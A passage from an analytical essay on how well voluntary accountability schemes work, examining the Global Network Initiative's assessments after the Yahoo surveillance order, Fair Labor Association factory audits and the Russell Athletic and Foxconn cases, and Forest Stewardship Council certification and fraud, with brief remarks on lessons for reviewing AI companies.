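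The Initiative seems not to have said publicly whether the story affected its verdict. Yahoo remained a member and passed the next two rounds, first as part of Verizon and then under new owners. Because the third round started in mid-2016, its assessors did not have to revisit the events of 2015, even though these were public knowledge by then. David Kaye, who was the UN expert on freedom of expression and by 2023 chaired the Initiative, warned in October 2016 that monitoring of the kind Reuters described could undermine the privacy people need to speak freely.

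### Secrecy law or a weak assessment?

The simplest explanation for the favourable verdict is that Yahoo could not legally tell its assessor about the order. US law bans companies from disclosing certain national security demands to assessors and board members as well as the public, so a more skilful assessor with a bigger budget would have faced the same restriction. The Initiative had admitted in January 2014 that it could not assess how companies responded to such demands. In July 2016, on the day of the second-round verdicts, Human Rights Watch (2016) wrote that "we have almost no information" on the subject.

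But without seeing anything classified, an assessor could have asked whether the security team has to approve any new tool that copies customers' mail, and whether the chief executive can bypass it. If executives could install such a tool without a security check, that was a weakness to report, whatever they had used it for. In 2014 Human Rights Watch proposed several other indirect tests, such as whether a company fights excessive secrecy, challenges overbroad demands and protects its users by technical means. Yahoo's assessor may have asked about all of this, but outsiders can't tell because the report is confidential. They also can't tell whether Yahoo was one of the companies that assessors told in 2014 to restrict access to user data.

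Secrecy law is therefore a good explanation for why the assessor missed the order, but it does little to justify the wording of the verdict. In its announcement, the Initiative listed legal limits on disclosure as a continuing challenge, yet it called Yahoo compliant without excluding the demands that nobody had been able to examine. A verdict that excluded those demands would have been no less accurate after the Reuters story.

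The board might have passed Yahoo even if it had known everything. Under the principles, companies may obey the law and are expected to challenge a demand only where appropriate. Yahoo had contested a surveillance order in 2007 and lost. Some of the legal experts Reuters consulted thought the 2015 order was lawful, while others thought Yahoo could have fought both its breadth and the requirement to write a special program. Reviewers looking for a good faith effort could have passed or failed Yahoo. The case reveals a large blind spot in the assessments, but it doesn't prove that Yahoo broke its commitments.

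The Global Network Initiative's assessments still have a blind spot around US intelligence orders, which its public report on the 2021/22 round lists among the things companies may be unable to disclose. The same report says every assessor told the board that it had sufficient access to information. "Sufficient" evidently means enough to answer the Initiative's questions, which takes much less information than finding out what happened.

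### Three members who left

The Electronic Frontier Foundation had foreseen this problem when it resigned in October 2013, three months before the first verdicts and about 19 months before Yahoo's security team discovered the scanning program.

Without accusing the companies of bad faith, EFF argued that secret orders prevented them from being frank, so it could no longer sign joint statements that relied on what they told it about the security of their products. It also doubted that audits, "no matter how independent", would uncover what governments made companies do in secret. It wanted serious reform of US surveillance before it would take part again.

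New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights left the Initiative in early 2016 because of how it was run. The board had just agreed terms for admitting a group of telecoms companies. In its resignation letter, *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership* (2016), the center argued that the Initiative should have settled its purpose and funding before admitting them. The Initiative's annual budget was under $1 million, and the telecoms companies were joining as observers at a steep discount. The center also considered the assessments too expensive for companies and too opaque for the public.

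Its sharpest complaint was about the standard, which the board had changed in spring 2015 to attract the telecoms companies. The board had removed the word "compliance" from the Initiative's principles and guidelines and replaced it with language about commitment and good faith. The center called this "not a meaningful standard" because it assumed that every member would meet it. The change may have mattered less in practice than the center implied in its letter, because the Initiative was already defining its verdicts in terms of good faith in January 2014. But the center's prediction has held up well. All seven telecoms and equipment companies that became full members in March 2017 passed their first assessment.

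Human Rights in China (HRIC), a founding member, resigned on 13 July 2016, six days after the second-round verdicts. HRIC (2016) praised the Initiative's work on policy and surveillance, and wrote that "rigorous implementation of the accountability framework" mattered more than ever. It said China was particularly difficult, since the country's huge market tempts companies to censor themselves, and that it would put its resources into other approaches. HRIC did not criticise the verdicts or any company in the statement, although the timing could suggest a rebuke.

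Human Rights Watch stayed in the initiative, though it called the first round of assessments "limited in scope" and told users to keep asking companies hard questions. It argued that members had at least opened themselves to some outside scrutiny, which other technology companies had not. Rebecca MacKinnon, a board member from the New America Foundation, a think tank, said in a release by the Global Network Initiative (2012) that the companies were "far from perfect" and that the point was to work with them so that they improved. Both sat on the board that approved the assessment results, so they had some stake in defending them. But EFF's letter also gave initiatives like this one much of the credit for making companies more aware of censorship and surveillance.

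The two sides disagree less than it seems from the resignations. A group has good reasons to stay if it wants influence over companies and early warning of problems. But if it allows its name to support an assessment's verdict, it needs to know that the verdict is sound, which it had no way of knowing for national security demands.

### A hypothetical sample of eight

Most government requests are not classified, but the assessors look at very few of them. The Initiative warns that its case studies are not statistically representative.

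Suppose, purely as a hypothetical, that a company made 200 decisions on government requests and broke its own rules in 10 of them. An assessor picks eight decisions at random. The chance of picking at least one breach is:

1 − C(190, 8) / C(200, 8) ≈ 34%

Here C(190, 8) is the number of ways to choose eight decisions from the 190 good ones, and C(200, 8) is the number of ways to choose eight from all 200. Dividing the first by the second gives about a 66% chance that all eight decisions are good and the assessor sees no breach.

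With a sample of 20, the chance of catching at least one breach rises to 66%, and with 50 it reaches about 95%. The size of the company hardly affects these odds. If it had made 20,000 decisions and 5% of them were breaches, a sample of eight would still catch at least one about 34% of the time. Rarer breaches are much harder to catch. If only two of the 200 decisions were breaches, the chance with a sample of eight would fall to about 8%.

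The Initiative does not choose cases at random, which can make breaches easier to find. Suppose NGOs have heard complaints about 20 of the 200 decisions, and those 20 include six of the ten breaches. An assessor who draws all eight cases from the NGOs' list has a 98% chance of finding at least one breach. Even four cases from the list would give a 79% chance, far better than eight random ones. People who complain usually have a reason, so critics can help assessors find breaches with a small sample. These numbers are invented, and the advantage disappears when outsiders don't know about a decision, as with Yahoo's order.

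A company can lower the odds that assessors find a breach, because it knows its own files best. If it keeps eight of the ten breaches off the list, a random draw from the remaining 192 decisions finds one of the other two only 8% of the time. If it keeps out all ten, the chance is zero. This can happen without dishonesty, since staff asked for good examples of their procedures will naturally think of cases where the procedures worked.

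Somebody also has to recognise a breach when the sample includes one. Assessors examined 88 cases in the fourth round. If 5% of all decisions were breaches, 88 random cases would include about four on average, with roughly a 1% chance of including none. A sample of that size could reveal a lot about the members as a group. But the Initiative does not judge how a company handled any individual case, so it publishes no count of how many of the 88 were breaches.

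## How well does the Fair Labor Association detect and correct abuses?

The Fair Labor Association gives outsiders far more evidence to judge it by than the Global Network Initiative, which gives them little more than verdicts. It publishes a report on each factory its assessors visit, with the faults they found and the brand's plan for fixing them. Assessors have found thousands of problems with safety, hours and pay, but far fewer cases of employers suppressing unions.

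The Association assesses factories against a workplace code that covers child labour, forced labour, harassment, hours, pay, safety and the right to form a union. It also checks whether a brand's head office has a working programme to prevent, find and fix abuses at its suppliers, and accredits the programmes that meet its standards. A brand can therefore be accredited while some of its suppliers break the code.

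### Visiting a factory

Under the Fair Labor Association's *Charter Document* (2021), the Association's staff, not the brand, choose which factories to assess. They pick from the brand's list of suppliers, using random sampling and risk factors such as country, workforce size and earlier violations. With the Association's approval, the brand can exclude minor suppliers, as long as these make up no more than 15% of its factories. A supplier is minor if the brand used it for no more than six months in two years or if it makes no more than a tenth of its output for the brand.

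The charter sets the starting sample at 5% of the factories that remain. In the 2000s the Association visited about 3% of its members' factories a year. If it had picked them at random, a given factory would have had about a 26% chance of a visit in ten years. The Association therefore relies heavily on brands to inspect their own suppliers, which is why the second level of checking exists.

The Fair Labor Association's staff also assign the assessor. Its *Approved monitoring organizations and assessors for manufacturing* lists seven firms and three freelancers that the board has approved for particular countries. Assessors can't visit a factory where they have done labour compliance work in the past 12 months. The charter also limits their other business with the brand, although the Association's executive director can waive that limit. Brands pay for the visits through a subsidiary of the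 Association, so an assessor doesn't depend on the brand to hire it again. These rules on assessors are clearly stronger than the Global Network Initiative's, which let a company choose its assessor and negotiate the contract.

Assessors interview workers and managers, inspect the building, and review payroll and time records. They send their report to the Association and the brand, which has 60 days to produce a corrective action plan. The Association publishes both the report and the plan. According to the Fair Labor Association's *Factory assessments*, the brand must keep updating the plan until it has dealt with every finding, although some problems may take longer to fix because of a country's politics or laws.

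The charter is meant to keep the factory anonymous. For example, a 2013 Fair Labor Association report covers a 200-worker clothing factory in China that supplied ABC Gruppen AB. The report gives the date and the assessor's name, but these details are not enough to identify the factory.

### Accrediting a brand's programme

A manufacturing company that joins commits to earning accreditation within five years, according to the Fair Labor Association's *Manufacturing standards*. The association's staff review the company's policies at its head office, then visit its suppliers and watch the company's own auditors at work. They also consider the factory reports and the company's response to complaints. They report their findings to the board, which has six directors from companies, six from universities, six from labour and civil society groups, and an independent chair. The board can grant accreditation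 by a simple majority.

The board reconsidered each accreditation every three years until 2023, when annual reviews replaced this process, according to the Fair Labor Association's *Fair Labor Accreditation Frequently Asked Questions*. Each review covers three of the Association's principles, and a full cycle takes three years.

If a company falls short, the board can put it under special review for 90 days, and can extend the review if the company needs longer. This also takes a simple majority, so the company directors can't block it on their own, whereas four company directors can at the Global Network Initiative. Expulsion requires two-thirds of the directors in each of the three groups, so three company directors can block it. The Association must make any expulsion public.

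The Association's early rules promised more than its current ones. Under the Apparel Industry Partnership's *Fair Labor Association Charter Document* (1999), the Association was to certify, after an initial period of two or three years, that a brand's goods came from factories that complied with its standards. It didn't require publication of factory results until 2002. Today it states that accreditation "does not mean that labor violations never occur", and companies can't use the accreditation badge to vouch for a particular product. The Association now claims only what its checks can support, as the Global Network Initiative did when it dropped the word "compliant".

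### What 805 audits found

Because the Association published its reports, an outsider could test whether it finds some kinds of abuse more readily than others. In *Corporate Social Responsibility and Freedom of Association Rights* (2012), Anner, a labour scholar at Pennsylvania State University, coded all 805 factory audits that the Association conducted between 2002 and 2010. Anner sorted 14,401 violations by subject and compared the results by country.

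Health and safety made up 40% of the violations, and wages, benefits and hours another 31%. Only 5% concerned freedom of association, which covers the rights to form a union, bargain collectively and strike. Auditors found less than one such violation per factory on average, but in most countries they found six or more safety violations per visit.

These percentages are shares of the violations auditors found, so they don't measure what proportion of the real violations auditors missed. If a factory had ten faulty fire extinguishers and one manager who sacked anyone who joined a union, the extinguishers would make up most of the count even if the auditor caught everything.

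Anner compared the Association's findings with two sets of expert ratings of labour rights in each country. If auditors were detecting union violations properly, they should have found more in the countries that experts rated worst. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the Association's figures correlated with the two sets of ratings at only 0.16 and 0.31, while the ratings correlated with each other at 0.63.

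That is suggestive, but 805 audits over nine years is only about 90 a year, spread over many countries, so a country's score for one year may rest on a handful of factories. Samples that small would weaken the correlation even if every auditor did a perfect job. They are a less convincing explanation where auditors found no violations at all. Both sets of experts rated Guatemala among the worst countries for labour rights, yet the Association's auditors recorded no union violations there in nine years, nor any in Sri Lanka, Jordan or the Dominican Republic. In 2004 they found no blacklisting of union members anywhere, while the US State Department reported strong evidence of it in Central American clothing factories.

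Factories were also worst at correcting union violations. When the Association revisited factories between 2007 and 2010, it reported full or partial success in fixing 38.5% of these violations, compared with 54.75% for working hours, 79% for health and safety and 85.5% for child labour. The Association compiled these figures itself and had a reason to make them look good, so the true rates may be lower. Factories that corrected some safety violations could still be unsafe. In 2010 the Association verified 126 completed plans for correcting safety violations, but it also found 36 violations in the same factories that nobody had addressed and 47 new ones.

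The remedies for union violations were weak. In the plans Anner examined, 47% of the proposals were to write a policy and 27% were to run a training course. These might help a manager who doesn't know the law, but they will do little about one who fired the organisers on purpose. Anner found no case between 2002 and 2009 in which a factory faced a penalty for a union violation.

### Hard to see, or not looked for?

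Anner blames the companies' influence. Brands join such schemes to avoid scandals, and child labour causes a far bigger scandal than the sacking of a union organiser. A strong union can also raise costs and stop production. The Association depends on these brands for much of its income. In 2010, membership dues provided $3.7 million of its $4.35 million income, and about two-thirds of the dues came from companies. Brands that find it too strict can leave for a less strict scheme. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, similarly argued in *Responsibility Outsourced* (2013) that corporate money had set the agenda of groups like the Association.

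The Association's history fits this explanation. During the negotiations of the 1990s, unions wanted it to pressure governments that restricted the right to organise. The proposal failed after the companies threatened to walk out, and the unions then left. Even under the 2021 charter, three company directors can block a change to the basic monitoring procedures.

A simpler explanation, which Anner accepts is part of the answer, is that some abuses are harder to detect than others. A blocked exit is easy to see, but an employer who promotes one organiser, dismisses another and hints that the factory might close leaves much less evidence. Workers also have good reason not to talk about such tactics to a stranger who will be gone the next day.

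The Association's own complaint procedure is some evidence for this. Anyone can submit a complaint about a member's factory, and if the Association accepts it, an investigator may look into the allegation. In the 19 complaints it investigated between 2002 and 2010, 32% of the violations concerned freedom of association and only 13% concerned health and safety. The same organisation, with the same funders, could evidently find union violations when workers told it where to look. But unions and their allies bring many of these complaints, so one would expect the cases to be about unions. The Association also accepted only 19 complaints in nine years, which kept the total small.

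Vietnam is a better test because auditors could identify the violation there without interviewing anyone. Vietnamese law did not allow independent unions, so no factory could meet the Association's standard. Better Work, a programme of the International Labour Organization and the World Bank, reported that 100% of the factories it assessed in Vietnam failed on this point. The Association's auditors recorded a breach of about one of its 24 union benchmarks per visit, and some left the section blank. At an Adidas supplier in 2007, they noted two breaches: the factory hadn't properly registered its collective agreement, and it had taken down the suggestion boxes for "maintenance".

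A 2008 report on a Nordstrom supplier acknowledged that all factories in Vietnam failed the standard. It recommended that workers be free to join a health and safety committee.

The difficulty of seeing violations can't explain these reports, but company influence might. Members were moving production to Vietnam and wouldn't have welcomed a standard that every factory there failed. However, auditors used to checking factories against local law could have written the same reports without pressure from brands. Separating the two explanations properly would require sending ordinary auditors and union specialists to the same factories and comparing their findings. On Anner's evidence, short visits probably account for much of the low count, while company influence is a more plausible explanation for what counts as a breach and why the remedies are weak.

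A reviewer at an AI company would face a similar imbalance. They could catch a fault like Anthropic's late round of tests by comparing two dates on a document, but the documents might look perfect even if a manager had pressured staff to call a model safe.

### Russell Athletic

The Association's best-known failure can't be blamed on short visits. In July 2008, workers at a Honduran factory owned by the sportswear company Russell Athletic began negotiating a collective agreement. They reported harassment and threats that the factory would close because of the union. Talks had broken down by October, and Russell announced that it would close the factory, citing economic reasons.

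Russell belonged to the Association, which commissioned two reports. The Cahn Group, a consultancy, visited the Kentucky headquarters of Russell's parent company and concluded that demand for fleece had fallen. It found no document there that gave the union as the reason, but said someone should also investigate in Honduras. ALGI, one of the Association's regular monitoring firms, then visited the factory and reported no tangible evidence of hostility to the union "beyond a shadow of doubt".

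This is a strange standard of proof for a labour inspection, because it put the burden on workers who had no access to the company's files. But the Association's own benchmarks, which Anner reprints, require the employer to provide proof of its reasons if there is a dispute over whether it closed a factory to stop a union.

After ten complaints about ALGI's impartiality, the Association turned to Adrián Goldin, a consultant to the International Labour Organization. Goldin found that ALGI had given almost no weight to what workers said, and had interviewed many of them in groups inside the factory, for a time with a manager outside the door. He concluded that the union was, "at least to a significant extent", the reason for the closure. The Association considered all three reports and decided that the closure was "principally a business matter".

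The Worker Rights Consortium, a rival body founded in 2000 by labour rights experts, university administrators and students, reached the opposite conclusion. It takes no money from brands, investigates mainly when workers complain, and publishes the factories' names. *Pitt and the Worker Rights Consortium* (Wooley, 2013) credits its investigators with uncovering the facts of the Russell case and making them public. Wooley was campaigning for the University of Pittsburgh to join the Consortium, so the account is partisan, but Goldin had also found that the union was a major reason for the closure.

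Universities could act on the Consortium's findings because a company needs a university's licence to sell shirts with its name on them. Under pressure from students, about 110 universities ended their contracts with Russell or let them lapse.

The Association ruled only then that Russell had violated workers' rights, and it placed the company under review. Lynda Yanz of the Maquila Solidarity Network, a Canadian labour rights group, had also pressed for this from inside the Association, whose board she joined in October 2009. The Consortium mediated a settlement between Russell and the workers, in which Russell agreed to reopen production in Honduras, recognise the union and bargain with it.

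That is a remarkable result for the workers, and the Association's review contributed to it. But the Association already had Goldin's report when it cleared Russell, and the main change after that was the number of lost contracts. Few workers can count on such help, which depended on students who cared, clothes with university logos, and Honduran unions with allies in the United States. More than half of the Association's complaint cases up to 2010 came from Central America and the Caribbean, where such alliances were common, while three came from China and none from Vietnam.

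### Foxconn and Apple

The Association began its biggest investigation in 2012, when Apple joined and asked it to examine Foxconn, which assembled iPhones and iPads in China. Newspapers had reported 13 suicides among Foxconn workers in 2010, and in 2011 an explosion at a factory making Apple products killed three people. Apple paid $250,000 in membership dues and also paid for the investigation.

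The resulting report, from March 2012, was 197 pages long, while an ordinary factory report had fewer than 16. It named the factories and included full survey results. The Association found that 43% of the workers interviewed had experienced or witnessed an accident, that employees worked more overtime than Chinese law allowed, and that Foxconn paid for unscheduled overtime only in blocks of 30 minutes, so 29 extra minutes went unpaid. Managers dominated the union, and most workers didn't know that it represented them.

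The Association's findings on Foxconn were critical, but its recommendations were weaker. It gave Foxconn until July 2013 to comply with the legal limits on working hours, so a private American organisation had accepted another 15 months of illegal overtime. It also told Foxconn to hold union elections without management involvement and to delete a ban on strikes from its handbook, but neither step would give workers an independent union or a legal right to strike.

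Anner's most damaging criticism is that the Association blamed excessive overtime at Foxconn, Apple's supplier, on high staff turnover and did not mention Apple's purchasing practices. Apple was paying for the investigation and had helped to cause the problem, but the investigators looked only at Foxconn. Apple had once ordered a change to the iPhone's screen at such short notice that Foxconn woke workers at midnight and started them on a 12-hour shift.

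A follow-up check by the Association credited Apple and Foxconn with real progress, according to Wooley. But SACOM, a labour rights group that spoke to workers, found harassment by managers, forced enrolment in the company-run union, and overtime far above the legal limit in factories making the new iPhone. Only 10% of the workers it surveyed knew that the Association had investigated, and some of those knew because managers had told them to prepare for the investigation. Wooley also objects that the investigators visited only a small subset of factories, and did so outside the busiest production period.

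Some of this is compatible with the Association's account, because Foxconn's action plan allowed it to break the law on overtime and still be on schedule. Outsiders could at least argue about this using evidence from the same factories.

### What publication made possible

Because the Fair Labor Association's reports were public, Anner, an academic with no special access, could find a pattern that no individual report would have revealed, and then check whether factories had corrected the faults. The reports weren't designed for this, and Anner describes the coding as tedious. He could not have done a similar study of the Global Network Initiative, because it publishes favourable verdicts and a selection of mostly unnamed cases, which can't be sorted by subject, company and country to find out what its assessors tend to miss.

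The Association's ordinary reports don't name the factory, so outsiders can use them to study the scheme as a whole but not to challenge a particular finding. If an auditor reports no union violations at a plant in Guatemala, a local union can't ask the workers there whether that is true. In the Russell and Foxconn cases, everybody knew which factories were involved, and other investigators produced evidence that contradicted the Association's.

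The factories may now be easier to identify. In 2025 the Association launched the Fair Labor Data Hub, a platform to help members meet its requirements for disclosing their suppliers. When a report omits a factory's name but gives its country, product and workforce size, a reader could sometimes identify the factory from the brand's supplier list.

### The record in 2025 and 2026

The Association now visits fewer factories than in the period Anner studied. The Fair Labor Association's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 59 factory assessments in 18 countries, for 58 member companies, compared with an average of about 90 audits a year between 2002 and 2010. According to the Association's *Manufacturing Assessments*, companies that hold only university licences stopped receiving the standard assessments in 2022, which may partly explain the drop. The assessors interviewed 2,782 workers in 2025,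 or about 47 per factory. Reports published in 2026 include visits to factories in Türkiye that supply Gymshark and factories in Indonesia that supply Fast Retailing, the owner of Uniqlo.

The findings in the Association's summaries for six countries are of familiar types, mostly overtime, safety and poor record-keeping. In Indonesia assessors also found that workers distrusted the grievance mechanisms. Violations of union rights hardly appear outside the section on complaints, where the Association reports that its mediators got 21 union leaders reinstated in 2025 after unlawful dismissals. The summaries are brief and don't count violations, so they can't show whether the imbalance that Anner measured is still as large. They suggest, though, that complaints remain the better way to find out about union-busting.

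The Association has made its complaint process somewhat stronger. Under the 2021 charter, a company could decline to continue with an investigation, which would then end with a public summary. The current standards require members to take part in any investigation the Association accepts. The board had no trade union representative when Anner wrote, but the Fair Labor Association's *FLA welcomes new company members at July 2025 board meeting* (2025) introduced a director from the Turkish union Öz İplik-İş.

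Complaints can still take years to resolve. Hong Seng Knitting, a Nike supplier in Bangkok with more than 3,000 workers, failed to pay people properly for days of leave early in the Covid-19 pandemic. In its account of 2025, the Association reported that all the affected workers had received the full amount after an independent investigation and "years of stalemate".

The largest gap is in China, the only country where the Association can't currently carry out its own factory assessments. Instead, it asks brands for extra samples of their internal audits, so the companies under review supply the evidence. In 2010, 39% of all workers in factories supplying the Association's members were in China.

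## What does Forest Stewardship Council certification verify, and does it change forests?

Satellites record how much of a forest is still standing, so researchers can measure the effect of certification by the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) without relying on the FSC's auditors. Certification had no detectable effect on deforestation in Mexico but may have slowed it in Indonesia. In central Africa, certified logging areas had far more large mammals than similar uncertified ones.

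These findings concern only the forests. A forest management certificate means an auditor has examined a forest and how its managers run it. A separate chain-of-custody certificate covers the sawmills, factories and traders that handle the wood. A trader can put the FSC label on wood from somewhere else even if the certified forest is well run.

### Who writes the rules

The FSC's more than 1,000 members set its standard. They include NGOs, Indigenous peoples' organisations and timber companies. According to FSC's *Governance*, they meet every three years in a General Assembly, which elects the board. Members belong to an economic, social or environmental chamber. Each chamber has a third of the votes, split equally between members from the Global North and the Global South. Holding a certificate doesn't give a company a vote, though some certified companies, such as IKEA, are also members,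 according to Eco-Business' *Debate over forest certification speaks of change, challenges*.

The FSC's rules require a motion to win a majority in every chamber and two-thirds of all votes, so no chamber can impose a rule on the others. But members holding just over half of one chamber's votes, about a sixth of the total, can block any change.

In 2022, a motion at an FSC meeting to make companies' sales of certified wood traceable won 74% of the vote but failed because the economic chamber voted 54% to 46% against it, according to Earthsight's *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting*. Earthsight, a British NGO that investigates illegal logging, reported that the chamber also blocked a rule that would have stopped companies from advertising a chain-of-custody certificate if they handled no FSC wood.

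Industry does not have sole control of the FSC. The most controversial change of 2022 allowed the FSC to certify plantations that had replaced natural forest between 1994 and 2020, and 90% of the environmental chamber voted for it. Supporters hoped it would push the companies responsible to compensate the communities they had harmed. Social and environmental members also defeated a proposal, popular with industry, that would have let the FSC expel members for denigrating it. Every chamber can use its veto to protect itself, but the veto is most useful to those who benefit from the existing rules.

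### One forest's certificate

A farming community in Durango, in northern Mexico, that owns a forest and wants to sell timber in Europe can apply to a certification body and pay it for an audit. The auditors compare the forest with the FSC's ten principles, which include obeying the law, respecting workers' and Indigenous peoples' rights, protecting wildlife and water, and planning the harvest. Since 2009 Mexico has had its own national version, with indicators suited to local conditions (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2015, *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?*).

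If the auditors find, for example, that loggers have cut too close to a stream and that the community has no written safety rules, they issue corrective action requests, which set out what the managers must change to get or keep a certificate. However, FSC rules have allowed certification bodies to approve forests that fell short on some points if the managers promised to improve, the environmental news outlet Mongabay reported in January 2016. The certification body publishes a summary of its findings. It alone decides whether to grant the certificate, as the FSC said when Earthsight asked how it was responding to repeated problems at a company in Brazil.

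A certificate lasts five years. Auditors return every year, and the certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the community is slow to correct its faults. Suspensions were rare among the Mexican forests that Blackman and colleagues studied, but of the roughly 100 Mexican forests certified since 1996, only 48 still had active certificates by 2015.

Researchers disagree about how much the corrective action requests achieve. In an earlier study, Blackman and two other colleagues examined more than 1,000 requests issued to 35 Mexican forests. Most were minor and procedural, and they focused more on social, economic and legal issues than on environmental changes in the forest. Newsom and Hewitt looked at 129 forests in 21 countries and found that most requests required substantial changes on the ground. However, the Rainforest Alliance published their study and also ran the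 certification programme being assessed.

### Who audits the auditors

Assurance Services International (ASI) has been the FSC's accreditation body since 2005. It approves certification bodies, and its own assessors then check their work. ASI's *SCS Global Services* (2025) describes a five-day check of one certification body's work in Victoria, Australia, in mid-2025. The Global Network Initiative's reviewers, by contrast, don't go back to a company to repeat any of the assessor's work.

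ASI does find failures. In December 2024 it suspended a certification body after finding evidence of "ghost audits", according to the FSC (2026). It suspended another for failing to ensure its impartiality after an unannounced check in India, according to FSC Asia Pacific's *ASI suspends the accreditation of Russian Register for chain of custody certification*. It also suspended BM TRADA, which had missed faults at a client and then failed to deal with the problem properly, according to FSC UK's *ASI suspends BM TRADA*. In Myanmar, ASI assessed every certification body working there, found serious risks to workers' rights at several certified companies, and eventually decided to reduce the area in which all the certification bodies could operate, according to FSC Asia Pacific's *Update on the implementation of the Core Labour Requirements in Myanmar*.

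These cases partly answer Earthsight's complaint, made over illegal logging in Ukraine, that the FSC punishes companies but not the certification bodies that approved them. But the punishment can be mild. BM TRADA was suspended for at most six months, during which it could not take on new clients but continued its yearly audits of existing ones. That is fair to the clients, who would otherwise lose their auditor through no fault of their own, but it leaves them with an auditor that ASI has just found unreliable.

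ASI sometimes acts only after outsiders complain. Residents and environmental groups around Gisborne, New Zealand, objected to the state of local certified forests. The NZ Herald reported that ASI then investigated the two certification bodies responsible, SGS and Preferred by Nature, and found four major failures in each one's work. A fifth could have led to a body's suspension. The FSC called it positive that neither had reached that number.

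The FSC also notes that ASI has recorded fewer major failures by certification bodies over the past decade, and takes this as a sign that the bodies have improved. During the same period, ASI began to concentrate on riskier cases, which should turn up more failures per visit. The decline is therefore good news if ASI made as many visits as before, but the FSC doesn't say whether it did.

### Does certification change forests?

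Comparing certified forests with uncertified ones can be a badly misleading way to measure what certification achieves. Suppose certified forests lose 0.5% of their trees a year and uncertified forests lose 1%. If the certified forests were already losing only 0.5% before they applied, certification didn't cause the difference. This can happen through self-selection, because well-run forests don't have to change much to pass and so are more likely to apply. In Mexico, the early promoters of certification also deliberately sought out well-run forests.

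The better studies therefore match each certified forest with similar uncertified ones, or follow the same forests before and after certification. Blackman and colleagues did both, using satellite images from 2001 to 2012 to measure forest loss in 64 Mexican forests that were certified at some point and 2,946 that never were. They first compared the certified forests with uncertified ones in the same region that were similar in characteristics such as size and terrain. Then they looked only at the 64 certified forests and compared the years when each had a valid certificate with the years when it did not. They also allowed for lasting differences between forests, such as a community that has always looked after its land. They found no significant effect on deforestation in any of these tests.

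This doesn't prove that certification has no effect. The forests lost only about 0.1% of their area a year on average, so there was little deforestation to prevent. In the matched comparison, certification appeared to raise forest loss by 0.03 percentage points a year, but the standard error (a measure of uncertainty) was just as large. These rounded figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about a quarter in the rate of loss to a rise of about 80%. The study also measured only forest clearing, so it would have missed any reduction in logging damage to forests left standing.

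*Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia* (Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak, 2015) found that certification helped forests in the Indonesian part of Borneo. The study matched 67 villages in four certified concessions, areas where the government lets a company cut timber, with 33 similar villages in uncertified ones. After 2006, when most of the certificates began, the trend in forest cover improved by about 5 percentage points more in the villages in certified concessions.

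The evidence for this figure is fairly weak. Its standard error was 2.9 points, so it is statistically significant only at the loose 10% level. All 67 villages were in four concessions, so one unusually good company could account for much of the difference.

The published formula also compares periods of different lengths. Miteva and colleagues take the forest lost in the six years from 2000 to 2006 and subtract the forest lost in the two years from 2006 to 2008, without converting either to a yearly rate. A village that lost one point of forest cover every year would score 6 − 2 = 4, even though nothing had improved. If the certified villages had been losing forest faster all along, they could therefore seem to benefit from certification when they hadn't. But Miteva and colleagues report that forests recovered faster in certified concessions after 2006, so the mismatch may not explain the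 whole result.

They also found that, relative to the matched villages, the share of certified villages reporting air pollution fell by 31 percentage points and the share reporting respiratory infections fell by 32. But the area of forest around gaps in the canopy grew by almost 4 square kilometres per village, as one would expect from selective logging.

In *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC* (*Nature*, 2024), Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues paired seven certified concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo with seven uncertified ones nearby. They set up 474 cameras and used nearly 1.3 million photos to calculate how often each species appeared. Mammals over 100 kg appeared 2.7 times as often in the certified concessions, and those between 10 and 30 kg appeared 3.5 times as often. Forest elephants appeared 2.5 times as often. There was no difference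 for mammals under 10 kg.

That pattern fits reduced hunting, because hunters prefer large animals, whose populations take longer to recover. The researchers also found fewer cartridges, snares and hunting camps in the certified concessions. Certified companies close old logging roads, ban the transport of wild meat, employ rangers and give workers other meat. Auditors can check most of these measures, though the researchers couldn't establish which of them explained the difference.

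For animals over 10 kg, the certified concession did better in all seven pairs. If certification made no difference and each pair were a coin toss, all seven would have the same result only once in 64 tries. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the seven certified concessions belonged to only five companies, so the pairs weren't fully independent.

Self-selection is harder to rule out. The cameras recorded each pair only once, between 2018 and 2021, so the study can't show whether the certified companies' forests had more elephants before the companies applied. One certified company also refused to let the researchers in, and it may have had something to hide. Two branches of WWF, an FSC member, helped pay for the research, according to Utrecht University's entry for *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC*. Even so, only a large initial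 difference between the forests would explain a gap of this size.

These three studies can all be right. Hunters can kill a forest's elephants without reducing its tree cover, so cameras can detect a benefit that satellites miss. There was also more deforestation for certification to prevent in Borneo than in Mexican forests that were hardly shrinking. Blackman and colleagues found only six earlier studies of forest certification that tried to account for self-selection, and only Miteva's reported less deforestation. Two others found no effect on deforestation in Peru and Cameroon. However, Zwerts and colleagues cite later research that links certification to less deforestation in central Africa.

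Researchers could settle more questions about certification's effects if they had better records from before it began. Miteva and colleagues criticise the FSC for not building detailed data collection into the programme. A scheme for AI companies should record how the companies behave before their first review, because there is no archive of past decisions about training runs comparable to the satellite archive for forests.

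### Following the wood

Suppose the community in Durango sells 1,000 cubic metres of certified logs to a sawmill. The mill buys another 1,000 from an uncertified forest and sells all 2,000 as certified. An auditor who saw every invoice would notice that the mill had sold twice as much certified wood as it bought, so the mill shows its auditor invoices for only half of its certified sales. Its customers' auditors see valid invoices from a certified mill and have no reason to object. To discover the fraud, somebody has to compare the mill's declared sales with what its customers say they bought.

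The FSC doesn't routinely do this, because companies don't have to report their volumes to it, according to Wood Central's *Will FSC Act on the Multi-Billion Dollar ‘Fraud’ in its Scheme?* (2025). Instead, ASI collects transaction records from companies in selected supply chains and looks for mismatches. Timberbiz reported that in one check on bamboo products, ASI found that some companies had hidden certified sales from their certification bodies. Peter Feilberg, who runs Preferred by Nature, told reporters that these checks cover a tiny share of the trade and often take one or two years, by which time people have already bought the products.

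Estimates of fraudulent FSC claims are high but uncertain. Phil Guillery, a former FSC integrity director, said that 20–30% of claims were false during his time there and that he had seen no sign of a decline. A current official, speaking anonymously, thought the true figure was probably higher. Earthsight put the value of fraudulent claims at $10–30 billion a year. The FSC called Guillery's figure unsubstantiated and outdated. Preferred by Nature replied that recent investigations still found widespread fraud. Wood Central describes no random sample behind any of these numbers, so they are best treated as informed guesses.

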